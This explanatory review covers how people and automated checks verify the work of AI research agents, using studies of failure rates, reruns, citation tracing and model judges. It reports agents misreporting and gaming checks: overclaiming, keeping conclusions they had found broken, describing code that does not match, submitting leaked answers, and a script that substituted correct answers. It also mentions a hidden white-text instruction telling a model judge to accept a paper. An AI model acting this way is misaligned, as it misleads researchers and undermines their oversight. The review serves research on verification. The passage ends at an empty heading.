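# Checking the results of AI research agents with human review and automated tests

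## What an agent produces and what checking it means

A research agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out steps of a research task itself, using tools such as code, databases or laboratory equipment. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it picks the next action within at least one stage of the research, which excludes a chatbot that a person prompts through every step. Some agents cover a single stage, such as searching the literature, while others go from an idea to a finished manuscript without human intervention.

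An AI research agent usually produces a written report, along with the code, data files and logs behind it. The report contains many claims, each a single statement that is either right or wrong. Checking the agent's work means deciding which claims to accept. Either a person or an automated check can do this. An automated check is any test that runs without a person, such as a proof checker or a second AI model.

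### From question to report

Suppose a lake ecologist has thirty years of weekly water temperature and chlorophyll measurements from forty lakes. Chlorophyll is a pigment that indicates how much algae the water holds. The ecologist asks an agent whether warm springs make the spring algal bloom come earlier, and by how many days per degree. Errors like the ones below occur regularly in real agent runs.

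Most of the frequencies come from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which ran eight combinations of agent software and language model on 100 tasks built largely from recent papers. A model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output, then checked all 800 runs, including code and logs, for 45 patterns of failure. On a sample of 50 runs, its labels matched those of human experts fairly well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The percentages are therefore only rough estimates.

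The agent first produces a restatement of the question in measurable terms. To turn "bloom" into a date, it picks the day when chlorophyll reaches its highest value of the year. That day is easy to compute, but in some lakes it marks the wrong event, because the yearly peak comes in August, with different algae. Fei and colleagues found this kind of substitution, in which the agent uses a measure it can obtain instead of the one the task needs, in 68.1% of runs.

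The agent next produces a literature list, with a line on what each source found. Agents that actually search seldom invent references. The more common error now is citing a source that exists and fits the topic but does not support the claim, such as a paper on ice melt cited for a figure about algae that it never gives. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) estimate in *Research with AI Agents* that current models with web search make this error in roughly a quarter to a half of citations. The judge that Fei and colleagues used flagged it in only 19% of runs, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate unless the judge rarely opened the sources.

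The plan states which lakes and years to include, which statistical model to fit, and what outcome would count against the idea. A plan can be flawed because no possible outcome would count against the idea. For example, if the agent intends to keep only lakes where the bloom "responds to temperature", it will find that blooms respond to temperature regardless of what happens in the lakes it excluded. In 44.6% of runs, the agent had made the condition for disproof impossible to meet.

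Code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing. The agent might group the weekly samples into months, which would mostly hide a shift of a few days. Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, saw the same mistake when they had coding agents reformat data from eight studies of mouse brains so that a standard program could predict behaviour from neural activity. One run used time bins so coarse that much of the neural dynamics disappeared, yet its predictions scored better than those from the researchers' own careful version, so anyone judging by the score would have chosen the damaged data.

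The analysis produces estimates, tables and figures. A comparison can be calculated correctly and still be uninformative. Fei and colleagues describe a run in which an agent forecasting the energy load of buildings reported that a simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%. But the network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation, where more than 60% is typical. The lake agent could make the same mistake by reporting that temperature predicts bloom dates better than a rival model that never fitted properly.

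Interpretation, the text of the report, is where agents overstate their results. For example, an agent might find no effect in twelve lakes and then write a summary about lakes in general. In 78.1% of runs, agents overclaimed and left out negative results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws on four attempts at autonomous research, warns that models tend to mistake errors for signal and to be too optimistic about middling results. It recommends collecting results from the raw data rather than from the model's account of them.

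The energy-forecasting agent had spotted its broken baseline. In its review section, it called the headline finding "uninterpretable", but it left the finding in the abstract. In the most frequent pattern, which occurred in 82.5% of runs, the agent diagnosed a critical problem and then reported its conclusion unrevised. Checking therefore requires someone or something to stop the result, as well as spot the error.

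### Four kinds of consistency

The ecologist's main result is that each extra degree of spring water temperature brings the bloom forward by four days. The main way to test this without redoing the project is to check whether it is consistent with other things. There are four kinds of consistency.

One is agreement with the agent's own data and code. The code, run on the data files, should give four days, and the methods section should describe what the code does. In 72.1% of the runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the report described a procedure that the code did not carry out as stated. The evidence against the claim was usually in the folder the agent had created. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports a related fault in a system called Agent Laboratory, whose papers did not disclose that it had tested its method on part of the data, or on new data it had generated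 itself. A reader cannot catch either fault from the report alone and needs provenance, the record that links each claim to the data, code or source it came from.

Agreement across repeated runs is the second kind. Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, had six language models run the same analysis of public appointments in a Canadian province 480 times in all, ten times at each combination of settings. Most runs found no significant relationship, but the estimated slopes differed in size and even in sign under identical settings, largely because the runs sorted records and treated missing values differently. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, specified the task more tightly by fixing the data, the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. After an AI auditor threw out a third of nearly 5,000 runs, the remaining runs still reached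 opposite conclusions, though some of those agents were told to look for support for the hypothesis.

Such disagreement does not show that any one run is wrong. When 29 human teams analysed whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, 20 found a significant effect and 9 did not. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) scored the human reports alongside agent analyses of the same question, and 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agent analyses were scored as "yes". The ecologist mostly learns from a wide spread how much the answer depends on choices that the question left open.

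The third comparison is with established knowledge, which makes a shift of four days per degree believable but not a shift of forty. Rawat and Flek (2026), in *Plausible but Wrong*, asked an older agent system, CMBAgent, to infer the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy. Its five runs gave answers spread over nearly three orders of magnitude, none of them near the published value, and the system flagged none as odd. Checking the literature would have caught all five. However, this comparison may lead a checker to reject a real discovery. It may also miss a wrong procedure, because the agent can have the published answer in its training data. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues caught agents reciting the known red-card result without analysing the data they were given.

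Last, the result has to answer the question asked. Fei and colleagues describe a task in which the agent was supposed to learn from examples how to solve a family of equations. The task's documentation happened to state the exact solution of one of them, and the agent submitted that formula without ever opening the training data. The formula had almost no error, but the agent had not learned to solve the family from examples.

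The lake result fails in the same place. The code does compute four days from the data. Suppose ten reruns give values between 3.8 and 4.3, and earlier studies report shifts of about that size. The result is still wrong after passing these three tests, because the ecologist asked about spring and the agent defined the bloom as the yearly peak, which falls in August in a third of the lakes. The ten reruns add little because each started from the same mistaken restatement of the question. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes the general point that hits sharing a model or a shortcut are correlated, so the evidence from accumulating them levels off.

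In another test by Rawat and Flek, a different one of the four failed. They asked CMBAgent to use observations of exploding stars to estimate the universe's share of dark energy and its present expansion rate. These data can determine only the share of dark energy, which all four completed runs got almost exactly right. But all four also reported the expansion rate as a measurement, when it only reflected the range of 50 to 90 that the agent had allowed at the start. The middle of that range, 70, is close to accepted values, so a reviewer would probably have missed the error when comparing the result with the literature, and would have noticed it only by asking what the data could support.

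### Wrong results that pass, right results that fail

Any check or reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is a wrong result that gets through, which puts a wrong number into the ecologist's paper. A false rejection is a correct result that gets thrown out, which loses a finding, perhaps permanently.

How much an acceptance is worth depends on more than the quality of the check. Take 1,000 results from agents, of which 10% are correct, and a check that accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 90 of the 100 correct results. It also accepts 90 of the 900 wrong ones. Half of what it accepts is wrong, even though it judges nine results in ten correctly. The same check does far better or far worse when the starting mix changes:

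| Correct among 1,000 | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 92% |

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, turn this into a measure of human work. If *p* is the share of correct results, *a* the rate of false acceptance and *r* the rate of false rejection, then for every correct result that survives the check an expert must look at

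1 + (1 − *p*) · *a* / (*p* · (1 − *r*))

accepted results. With the numbers above that is 2; with only 1% correct it is 12. They also point out why plain accuracy misleads here. When 10% of results are correct, a check that rejects everything is right 90% of the time and useless. For problems where correct answers are rare, they would cap the rate of false rejection and then remove as many wrong results as possible.

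The 10% is an assumption, and the true figure varies by field and task. It can be low. In the first experiments by Zhang and Branson, 11 of 48 runs (23%) matched the researchers' reference on every outcome measured, though a few of the mismatches were harmless. Newer models did better but still made errors.

Kamitani and Shirakawa express the same arithmetic as odds. The odds that an accepted result is correct equal the odds before the check multiplied by the ratio of how often the check accepts correct results to how often it accepts wrong ones. In the worked case, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so the final odds are even. Their own example is pictures reconstructed from brain activity. A test of whether a picture looks realistic might accept 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones. Applied to the 1,000 results, that test would accept 905, and nine in ten of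 those would be wrong, about the same share as with no test. If the test is instead to pick the true image out of 100 candidates, the rates might be 90% and 1%, and only 9 of the 99 accepted results would be wrong. Language models learn to produce text that people find plausible, so judging their results by whether they look convincing tends to become more like the first test.

Retrying makes this worse, and an agent can retry quickly. If a wrong result has a 10% chance of being accepted on each attempt, it has a 52% chance of being accepted at least once in seven independent attempts (1 − 0.9⁷).

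### Three roles for people

A person can judge a finished result, correct work in progress, or set limits beforehand. In the lake project, judging means reading the report and the files behind it, then deciding whether to accept the four-day figure. Correcting means noticing, while the agent works, that it has defined the bloom by the yearly peak, and changing the definition before any code depends on it. Setting limits means deciding before the agent starts that only dates before June count and that it may not drop lakes.

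Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sorted 19 research systems by when human feedback mainly enters. It came after the task in seven, during it in nine and before it in three. Their "before" category is somewhat broader than setting limits, since it includes planning with the agent. They consider review at the end inadequate by itself. The August peak shows why, since the mistake is in every table by then. Earlier feedback also has drawbacks, because correction during the task needs somebody watching and limits help only against errors that somebody foresaw.

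### Why checking is the bottleneck

All three roles take time from people who know the subject, and agents do not increase the number of such people. According to *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (2026), researchers can tell a supported answer from a misread or invented one only by redoing the work, which makes verification the limiting factor. In an everyday example from Lotz and Wenzel, ten minutes of AI-assisted searching yields 10 to 50 references, which someone still has to read.

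Better models may not close the gap between generating results and checking them. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that an improvement in generating lets one person produce many more plausible results with little effort, whereas an improvement in checking still has to be applied to each result separately. The argument is weakest where checking is easy and reliable. In mathematics, a proof assistant is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof, which rules out accepting an invalid proof of the theorem as stated, as *NOVA* (2026) notes. Laboratory tests and simulations let some wrong results through, and some hypotheses would take years to test. The lake project has no proof assistant, and agents cannot reliably make up for this by checking their own work. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery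 pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that agents working on a pipeline for fruit-fly experiments struggled most when no criterion existed in advance and they had to judge their own solution.

The materials needed for a check are often missing as well. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had publicly released code, but only 38% had publicly released random seeds or execution logs, which a reviewer would need to repeat a run.

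## What automated checks can and cannot establish

Automated checks differ in how much a pass proves and in how easily an agent can pass without being right. Ding and colleagues rank proof checkers highest on these two criteria, followed by tests that execute a program, then physical measurements and simulators, then tracing a claim to its source, and last a language model's own opinion. Reruns of code and statistical corrections belong in the middle of this order, because both are mechanical but check only part of what makes a result right.

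Each claim has its own rank, so claims in one report can have very different support. Suppose an agent searches for a formula to fit a set of measurements. New data strongly test how well the formula predicts, but they barely test whether it is the true physical law, since many other formulas would fit as well. Ding and colleagues warn that an untested claim often seems more credible because it appears beside a well-tested one.

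### Proof checkers, tests and simulators

A proof checker takes a theorem and its proof, both written in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from its assumptions, regardless of how the agent describes it. But the kernel cannot check whether the formal theorem means what the mathematician intended, so a person still has to approve the statement and its assumptions. For example, a theorem about certain whole numbers might accidentally require each of them to be both even and odd. No number is both, so the theorem is trivially true and easy to prove.

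An executable test runs a program on inputs for which the right output is known. A pass shows that the program works on those inputs. The ecologist from the lake project could create artificial lakes in which the bloom comes four days earlier per degree, and test whether the agent's code recovers the four days. If the artificial lakes bloom only once a year, the code will pass but will still go wrong in real lakes that have a second, larger bloom in August.

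A simulator takes a proposed design or hypothesis and computes what should follow from it. If the results agree with the proposal, the proposal fits the physics built into the simulator. Some simulators are trained models, which weakens the check. Ding and colleagues give the example of a learned weather simulator whose forecast violates a conservation law. Its confidence score can stay high because the score reflects performance on cases similar to its training data.

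Physical instruments avoid this problem, but a person or a program must still interpret the readings. The robotic laboratory A-Lab synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny of how it identified them showed that its success depended as much on analysing the measurements as on the chemistry.

### Reruns of code

A rerun executes the agent's code on the agent's data a second time. If the numbers match, the code produces the reported result. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with research written by agents. The study started with 188 code repositories released alongside reports by AutoSOTA, an automated system for developing machine-learning models. It had to exclude 92 of them, mostly because the data or the trained model weights were unavailable. Of the remaining 96, 33 reproduced their reported numbers. In eight of those 33, the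 code did not do what the report described, leaving 25 whose numbers and code both matched the report.

A rerun cannot catch the eight mismatches, because repeating a wrong procedure produces the same number. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes how such mismatches can arise. One agent was supposed to build a planning method into a particular model architecture, but training was slow and the run hit its limits after 1% of the steps. The agent then rewrote the script around a simpler and more familiar method. Rerunning the new script could confirm its numbers, but only comparing it with the plan would reveal the substitution.

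A rerun can also fail when the reported result is correct. One AutoSOTA report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, and the rerun produced 30.66. The file that should have held the trained weights was a web page, so only the last stage of the method could run. ReAgent, the auditing system that Shen and colleagues built, therefore labelled the case "blocked" instead of "mismatched". The figure of 33 in 96 is best read as the share that reruns confirmed, since some of the others may be correct. It comes from a single system in machine learning, and Shen and colleagues caution that it may not carry over to other agents or to human researchers.

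### Tracing numbers and citations

Tracing a number in the report means looking for the record behind it. The simplest method is to search the agent's output files for the same value. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found that this method fails on the most common kind of error. They labelled 256 numbers by hand from 18 papers that agents had written for a public benchmark. Of the 211 numbers that reported actual results, 53 lacked proper support, but 47 of those 53 appeared in the agent's files as the value of something else. For example, one paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57 for a quantum circuit, but the matching entry was a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. Searching for the value accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers.

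Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that uses no language model. It first finds every entry in the result files that equals the reported number after rounding. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on each entry. If *C* is the set of words around the number and *E* is the set of words in the label, the score is

|*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| · |*C*|)

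Shared words raise the score, up to 1 when the two sets are identical, and long generic labels lower it. The checker then repeats the search with ten false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, these lie between 0.4573 and 0.4593. The checker certifies the number only if its score is at least 0.12 and is higher than the score of every false value. The comparison with false values protects against coincidental matches, and it reduced the share of values constructed to be wrong that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%.

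They also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same evidence that the human labellers had seen. The comparison covers 129 numbers, of which the labellers had judged 94 traceable:

| Method | Accepted | Accepted and traceable | Share of the 94 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Strict checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Model and checker agree | 52 | 51 | 54% |

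The sample deliberately included extra numbers that the checker had certified. Across the papers as a whole, the checker certifies only about a third of the traceable numbers. More than half of the numbers it doesn't certify are traceable, so treating them as false would usually be wrong. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can, then using a language model to sort the rest for human review.

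Checking a citation requires finding the source and confirming that it supports the claim. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science*, tested Brain Researcher, a system that guides and records the work of agents analysing brain-imaging data. They counted a claim as supported only if the cited evidence could be found and backed it up. Brain Researcher raised the share of supported claims from 4.6% to 22.0%. Among the citations that still failed, 65% pointed to a real source that was off topic and 28% to one that gave only partial support, so a program that only checks that references exist would have passed nearly all of them.

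A claim can be false even when it is perfectly traced to its evidence. Ding and colleagues note that an agent reading a chest X-ray can point to a real shadow on the image and still give the wrong diagnosis.

### Statistical safeguards

An agent that tries enough analyses will find a pattern by chance. If it runs 20 independent tests for effects that do not exist, using the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% here and keeps the overall chance of a false finding below 5%. The correction fails if the agent leaves out the tests it abandoned. If it counts only five of the 20, the threshold becomes 1%, and the chance of a false finding rises to about 18%.

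*OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) builds three checks, all written in ordinary code, into a system that takes raw data and writes a complete paper. One, an idea check, runs before the experiments and requires at least three literature searches and a statement of what result would count against the hypothesis. Another, a rigour check, runs when the experiments end. It rejects the result if no code ran successfully, if the agent never loaded the dataset, or if a reported number is missing from the programs' recorded output. It corrects for every test the agent attempted, including those the agent dropped, and requires the main finding to come from an analysis that the data supported. It also looks for circular predictions, where the inputs already contain the quantity to be predicted.

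Last, a claim check runs on the manuscript. It matches each number to the recorded output and each claim to a recorded analysis.

Li and colleagues describe this as a guarantee that every reported number is traceable, but the rigour check only tests whether a number appears in the output. That kind of search missed most of the misattributed numbers in the benchmark papers. Matching claims to analyses should catch some of those it misses. Li and colleagues also point out that tracing does not directly change the text their model judges score. A high score from those judges is therefore poor evidence that a paper's numbers are sound.

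Correcting for multiple tests assumes that each test measures the right thing. Chen and colleagues describe a schizophrenia study in which this assumption failed. The hypothesis was that patients and healthy people differ more in the connections between groups of brain networks than in the connections within them. Brain Researcher can run many defensible versions of one analysis to see how much the answer depends on the choices made, but after a server fault, a general-purpose coding agent took over. The agent counted every version with a p-value below 0.05 as support, even when the difference ran in the opposite direction, so the hypothesis appeared to hold in almost every version.

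The automated review missed the error, which a human reviewer found by inspecting the code and outputs. After the correction, 12 of 24 comparisons supported the hypothesis. These were all the comparisons using either of two connectivity measures, and none using the other two measures supported it. The team then added an automated check that the result is in the predicted direction. Many automated checks are probably added this way, after a person catches a mistake.

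Brain Researcher also checks whether an analysis ran properly separately from what it supports. Before each step, a rule checker compares the proposed command with the tool's specification, including its inputs, parameters and version. After the analysis, a separate review layer marks each claim as accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred. In one project, an agent pooled 21 studies of social cognition in different cultures and completed a map of brain activity for each group. The review layer blocked a claim about the medial prefrontal cortex from counting as confirmed because each group had only six to eight entries, against a recommended minimum of 17, and the mix of tasks differed between groups. In another project, on cocaine use, a search through 70 combinations of measures found nothing that survived correction. The review layer blocked that result too, and the system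 turned it into a replication plan.

Chen and colleagues tested the review layer on 60 prepared cases. The layer accepted none of the 16 invalid cases and blocked none of the five valid ones. For the other 39, the correct response was a warning. With only 16 invalid cases, the true rate of false acceptance could be as high as 19%. They assembled the cases after adding the check on direction, so the test provides little evidence about whether the layer would catch errors that nobody has thought of.

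### Model judges

A model judge is given the report, a set of instructions and sometimes the agent's files. A pass shows only that this model, given these instructions, rated the work acceptable. Developers use model judges anyway because they can comment on interpretation and novelty, which mechanical checks do not cover.

Ding and colleagues collect evidence of several biases in model judges. These judges give higher scores to text they can easily predict, such as their own writing, whatever its quality. They also favour longer answers, and the order in which answers appear affects their verdicts. A judge can consistently return the same wrong verdict. The text under review can also manipulate the judge, for instance with an instruction to accept the paper, written in white on a white page.

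*A Society of AI Scientists*, a 2026 preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, describes 936 agents from 35 laboratories that wrote 936 computational studies over twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work (summarised in Maier, 2026, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*). One laboratory founded a journal whose referees, all language models, read only the text. These referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the corrected text disclosed the limitation.

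If an objection counts as a rejection, the referees accepted six of the 16 corrected drafts and five of the 16 broken ones, so acceptance raised the odds that a draft was sound by a factor of only 1.2. In a separate basic test, the researchers gave text-only judges text with its words scrambled, and all 21 set-ups of the judges failed.

The journal did better when its reviewers looked at the code. During an outage, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found that each one's code did not match its claims. One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer, and a rerun would have reproduced this substitution. The editor's warning prompted another agent to audit its own submission, and it found leaked answers. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

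Later, a guest editor turned 276 of the text-only referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees had often found real problems, but their labels were a poor guide to how serious the problems were. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* quotes Ahmad and colleagues as finding that agents who judged only the text often "overlooked errors in experimental code".

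Running code is much less useful for checking what the numbers mean. Agents in the same study recomputed main findings from saved output and reproduced every one they tested. Yet of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that no effect exists. That conclusion does not follow even if every number is right, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

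### Why independence matters more than the number of judges

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge accepts 10% of wrong results. If their errors are independent, three judges will all accept only 0.1% of wrong results. But if half of each judge's errors are shared by all the judges, because they were trained on similar data, at least 5% of wrong results will get past every judge, however many there are.

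Shared blind spots appeared among the 936 agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models. Discussion between models may not remove these blind spots. Ding and colleagues note that a model sometimes changes a correct answer when another model confidently gives a different one, so a group can agree without any new evidence.

Checks that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. In the comparison of tracing methods, 35 of the 129 numbers were not traceable. The language model wrongly accepted 11 of these, and the strict checker, which matches words, wrongly accepted six. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept about two of the same numbers (35 × 11/35 × 6/35 ≈ 1.9). They both accepted one. The counts are small, and the model depended on the checker to retrieve its evidence, but the result fits the idea that the two fail for different reasons.

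One defence of model judges is that a panel of models from different developers can balance out individual quirks. The most favourable measurement comes from Chen and colleagues, who used three models to judge whether citations supported the claims they were attached to. Human reviewers audited 272 of the roughly 1,360 scored results and agreed with 96% of the verdicts. Where they disagreed, the reviewers never changed a verdict from supported to unsupported or the reverse. However, the three judges were among the systems being tested, so they may have favoured their own answers. The question was also narrow, and the judges had a specific source to compare with each claim.

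AI judges from different developers agree less when they assess a whole paper. The benchmark that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied used GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to decide whether each paper was honest about its methods and numbers. They had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 grade 30 of the papers again with the same instructions. GPT-6 Astra had passed six of them, and Claude passed 12. When each judge repeated its own grading, it gave the same result on at least 93% of the criteria, but the two judges agreed with each other on only 82%.

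Both judges ranked the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, so favouritism does not obviously explain the gap. The judges also ran in different software, so the difference in models may not be the only cause. The benchmark's main result, that only 21 of 135 papers passed, depends heavily on which judge did the grading.

The other reply, which has stronger evidence, is that judges do better when they run the code. Shen and colleagues compared three automated auditors built on the same model, GPT-5.4. The first only read the repositories. It flagged all 28 whose code did not match the report, but it also flagged 66 of the 68 sound ones. The second was Codex, a general coding agent that could also run experiments. It correctly judged both the code and the numbers in 35% of repositories. In one case it simplified an experiment to save computing time and wrongly concluded that the result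 could not be verified.

The third auditor, ReAgent, lists the claims in the report, links each one to the relevant code, and then runs experiments to test it. It was right on both counts in 71% of repositories. Since the underlying model was the same, the difference came from the procedure. ReAgent still missed five of the 28 mismatches and wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 sound repositories, so its verdicts are more useful for directing a reviewer's attention than for replacing the reviewer.

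### What research systems release for checking

Most of these checks need materials that only the agent's developers can provide. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released code but only 38% had released seeds or logs. They did not test whether the code still works. Some AutoSOTA repositories were missing data or weights, so a reviewer could probably rerun fewer than 83% of the systems.

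Only nine systems (38%) had a reported method for checking whether their ideas were new. Proofs, tests and reruns cannot establish novelty, and developers often rely on ratings by people or models instead. These ratings are a weak guide to whether an idea will work. Ding and colleagues cite a study in which researchers carried out ideas from both language models and people, and ideas rated highly novel as proposals did not hold up.

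Nine of the systems reviewed use the results of one experiment to choose the next. Only one, a materials laboratory called CAMEO that predates language-model agents, based that choice on a physical measurement. Seven relied on signals such as an internal metric, a benchmark score or an automated reviewer. The developers of the ninth claimed that it used results to choose experiments but released no evidence of how it did so.

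One person read the papers behind the systems and assigned all the labels, and a second person independently relabelled ten of the systems. They agreed on 90% of the labels for released materials, but on only 60% for novelty checks and 50% for the degree of autonomy. The figures for code and seeds are therefore the most reliable. The finding that only one system in nine was guided by outside measurement is less certain, because it depends partly on the autonomy labels. The second person saw only abstracts, which rarely include such details, so the comparison does not show which labels were wrong.

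## How scientists check an agent's results

An agent's own report of success is weak evidence. Ding and colleagues cite a test in which an agent claimed to have completed all eight tasks, but verification confirmed none. Scientists therefore look for evidence that the agent did not supply. They redo the analysis, read the literature behind a claim, try cases with a known answer, compare the finding with what chance would produce, and inspect the steps between the raw data and the result.

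### Redoing the analysis

In a blind replication, a scientist answers the agent's question from the same data without seeing the agent's code. The ecologist from the lake project could give a colleague the measurements and ask how the timing of spring blooms depends on temperature. The colleague has no particular reason to define the bloom as the yearly peak, as the agent did. The two answers would probably differ, and tracing the difference would lead to the August blooms. Someone who started from the agent's code might accept its definition without noticing.

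Edison Scientific's agent system, Kosmos, takes a dataset and a broad research goal, works for up to 12 hours, and links every statement in its reports to code or a paper. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Kosmos* how researchers redid one of the system's analyses, on which blood proteins affect scarring of the heart muscle. The researchers used the same data but a different software package. Of the 32 proteins that passed the significance threshold, 31 appeared in both analyses. Both also ranked SOD2 first, with effects of −0.231 (Kosmos) and −0.258 (the researchers).

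Agreement this close makes a coding error unlikely, but it cannot reveal a fault in the shared data. The agreement also did not extend to Kosmos's explanation of the effect, which was that a genetic variant disrupts a site where a small regulatory RNA binds. Databases that predict such sites list none at that position.

A replication is weaker evidence when the person or agent doing it has seen the expected answer. To check a finding about Alzheimer's disease, the Kosmos team gave its data-analysis agent the claim, including the exact point where a decline was supposed to speed up (0.5754 on a scale of disease progression). All five runs supported the claim. An agent given the number can stop at the first analysis that reproduces it, so these five agreements probably add less evidence than a single agreement from an analyst who had not seen it.

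Failed replications are hard to interpret, partly because human research often fails to replicate too. Ding and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate 18 published studies centred on language models, in which none of the studies whose code would run could be fully reproduced. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a larger test, in which AI agents tried to reproduce papers accepted for talks at a leading machine-learning conference. Of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight. The agents may have lacked data or made mistakes, so the claims they failed to reproduce are not necessarily false.

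### How accurate Kosmos's statements were

Mitchener and colleagues also measured accuracy one statement at a time. They took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and classified each statement as data analysis, literature or interpretation. Expert scientists then marked each one as supported or refuted. The experts could see the dataset and the report, including its figures, but not the code or the cited papers behind the statements.

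The rubric depended on the type of statement:

- For data analysis, the expert tried to reproduce the claim with a new analysis. The numbers did not have to match exactly if the central idea held.
- For literature, the expert searched for papers that supported or contradicted the claim. Any obviously wrong part made the whole statement refuted, but a statement that was partly supported and partly unclear could pass.
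- For interpretation, the expert did no analysis. The expert read a summary of the relevant findings, assumed that it was correct, and judged whether the statement was a reasonable inference from it.

The published percentages imply these counts:

| Type of statement | Supported | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
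| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples. If experts support a share *p* of *n* statements, the interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The sample included only 19 interpretation statements, so the true rate could be anywhere from about one in three to three in four, though it is still probably lower than the rate for data analysis. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically important, and their evaluators noted that its claims are often too strong.

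The formula assumes that the 102 statements are independent, which they are not. A typical Kosmos narrative makes 25 claims based on only eight or nine agent runs, so one faulty run could make about three claims wrong. Some topics may also suit Kosmos better than others, which would raise or lower the accuracy of a whole report.

The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of statements per report (34 here) and *ρ* is the correlation between statements in the same report. Even a correlation of 0.05 would make the 102 statements equivalent to about 38 independent ones and widen the overall interval to roughly 64–89%. Three reports are too few to estimate the correlation, so the true uncertainty exceeds the table's figures by an unknown amount. Reviewers' errors add to this uncertainty.

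The 79.4% also depends on how the team handled a third answer, "unsure". The team checked whether each "unsure" meant that the expert couldn't do the analysis or that the statement was unclear. For unclear statements, the team clarified the wording or added information, and the expert then had to choose between supported and refuted. The 79.4% therefore includes judgments of some revised statements, but an ordinary reader sees only the originals.

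Mitchener and colleagues do not report how many answers began as unsure. If there were ten and all ended as supported, the experts would have confirmed only 71 of the 102 statements as written, or 70%. Leaving those ten out would give 71 of 92, or 77%. If all ten had ended as refuted instead, leaving them out would give 81 of 92, or 88%.

The experts assumed that the underlying findings were right when they scored interpretations, so the interpretation score doesn't account for errors in those findings. If an interpretation rests on one data-analysis statement, and both types of statement are right as often as in the sample, the finding and the inference would both be right only about half the time (0.855 × 0.579 ≈ 0.50).

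A claim marked "refuted" could still be true. Kosmos found that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one group of membrane lipids in cooled mice and 30.0% in mice kept warm. It concluded that the cooled mice were remodelling their membranes to cope with the cold. The expert rejected this because the figure for untreated mice fell between the two and the difference might be too small to matter, but said more detailed data could still support the idea.

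### Reading the sources

The literature score measures how often experts could find support for a claim. It doesn't measure whether Kosmos cited the right paper for that claim, because the experts were instructed not to open Kosmos's links.

Confirming that a source supports a claim means reading it with the claim's exact wording in mind. For example, an expert refuted a statement that carnosine, a small molecule found in muscle and brain, has specialised roles at the cell membrane, where it binds metals and removes certain harmful by-products. Carnosine does bind metals, so a reader who checked only that part would have accepted the statement. But carnosine dissolves in water and also protects molecules away from the membrane, and the expert found little evidence that it removes those by-products.

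Sometimes the established source is wrong. Qazinform describes how the chemist Sebastian Pios noticed that an AI model's predicted boiling points kept disagreeing with a widely used reference database. He assumed the model was wrong, but when he checked the original papers, he found the errors were in the database.

### Comparing a finding with chance

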